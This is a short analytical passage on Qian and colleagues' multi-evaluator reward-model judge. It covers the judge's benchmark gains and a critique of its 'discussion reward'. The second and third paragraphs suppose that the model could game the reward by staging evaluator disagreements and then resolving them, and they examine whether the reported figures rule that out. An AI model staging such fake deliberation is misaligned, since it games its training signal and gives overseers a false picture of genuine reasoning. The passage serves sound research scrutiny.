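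In Qian and colleagues' experiments, adaptive weights raised accuracy from 89.74% to 91.33% on RewardBench and from 84.98% to 87.54% on RM-Bench, two tests of how well a model judges answers. The model's verdicts also mostly stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. This consistency matters for a judge, but it doesn't show whether the model exploits its rewards.

The discussion reward looks easy to exploit. When the evaluators hold a discussion and the verdict is correct, the model receives a reward of 1.0 if any evaluator changed position and 0.3 if none did, so it could learn to stage a disagreement and then resolve it.

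Qian and colleagues tested whether the discussions were genuine. On RewardBench, when an evaluator changed its vote, the final verdict was correct 91.0% of the time, which they compare with 50% for random changes. But the model was correct on 91.33% of all RewardBench cases, so staged changes could produce nearly the same figure. Cases that cause disagreement may be harder than average, so the discussion could still be helping. A more direct test would be to replace one evaluator's argument with an irrelevant one and check whether the verdict changes.
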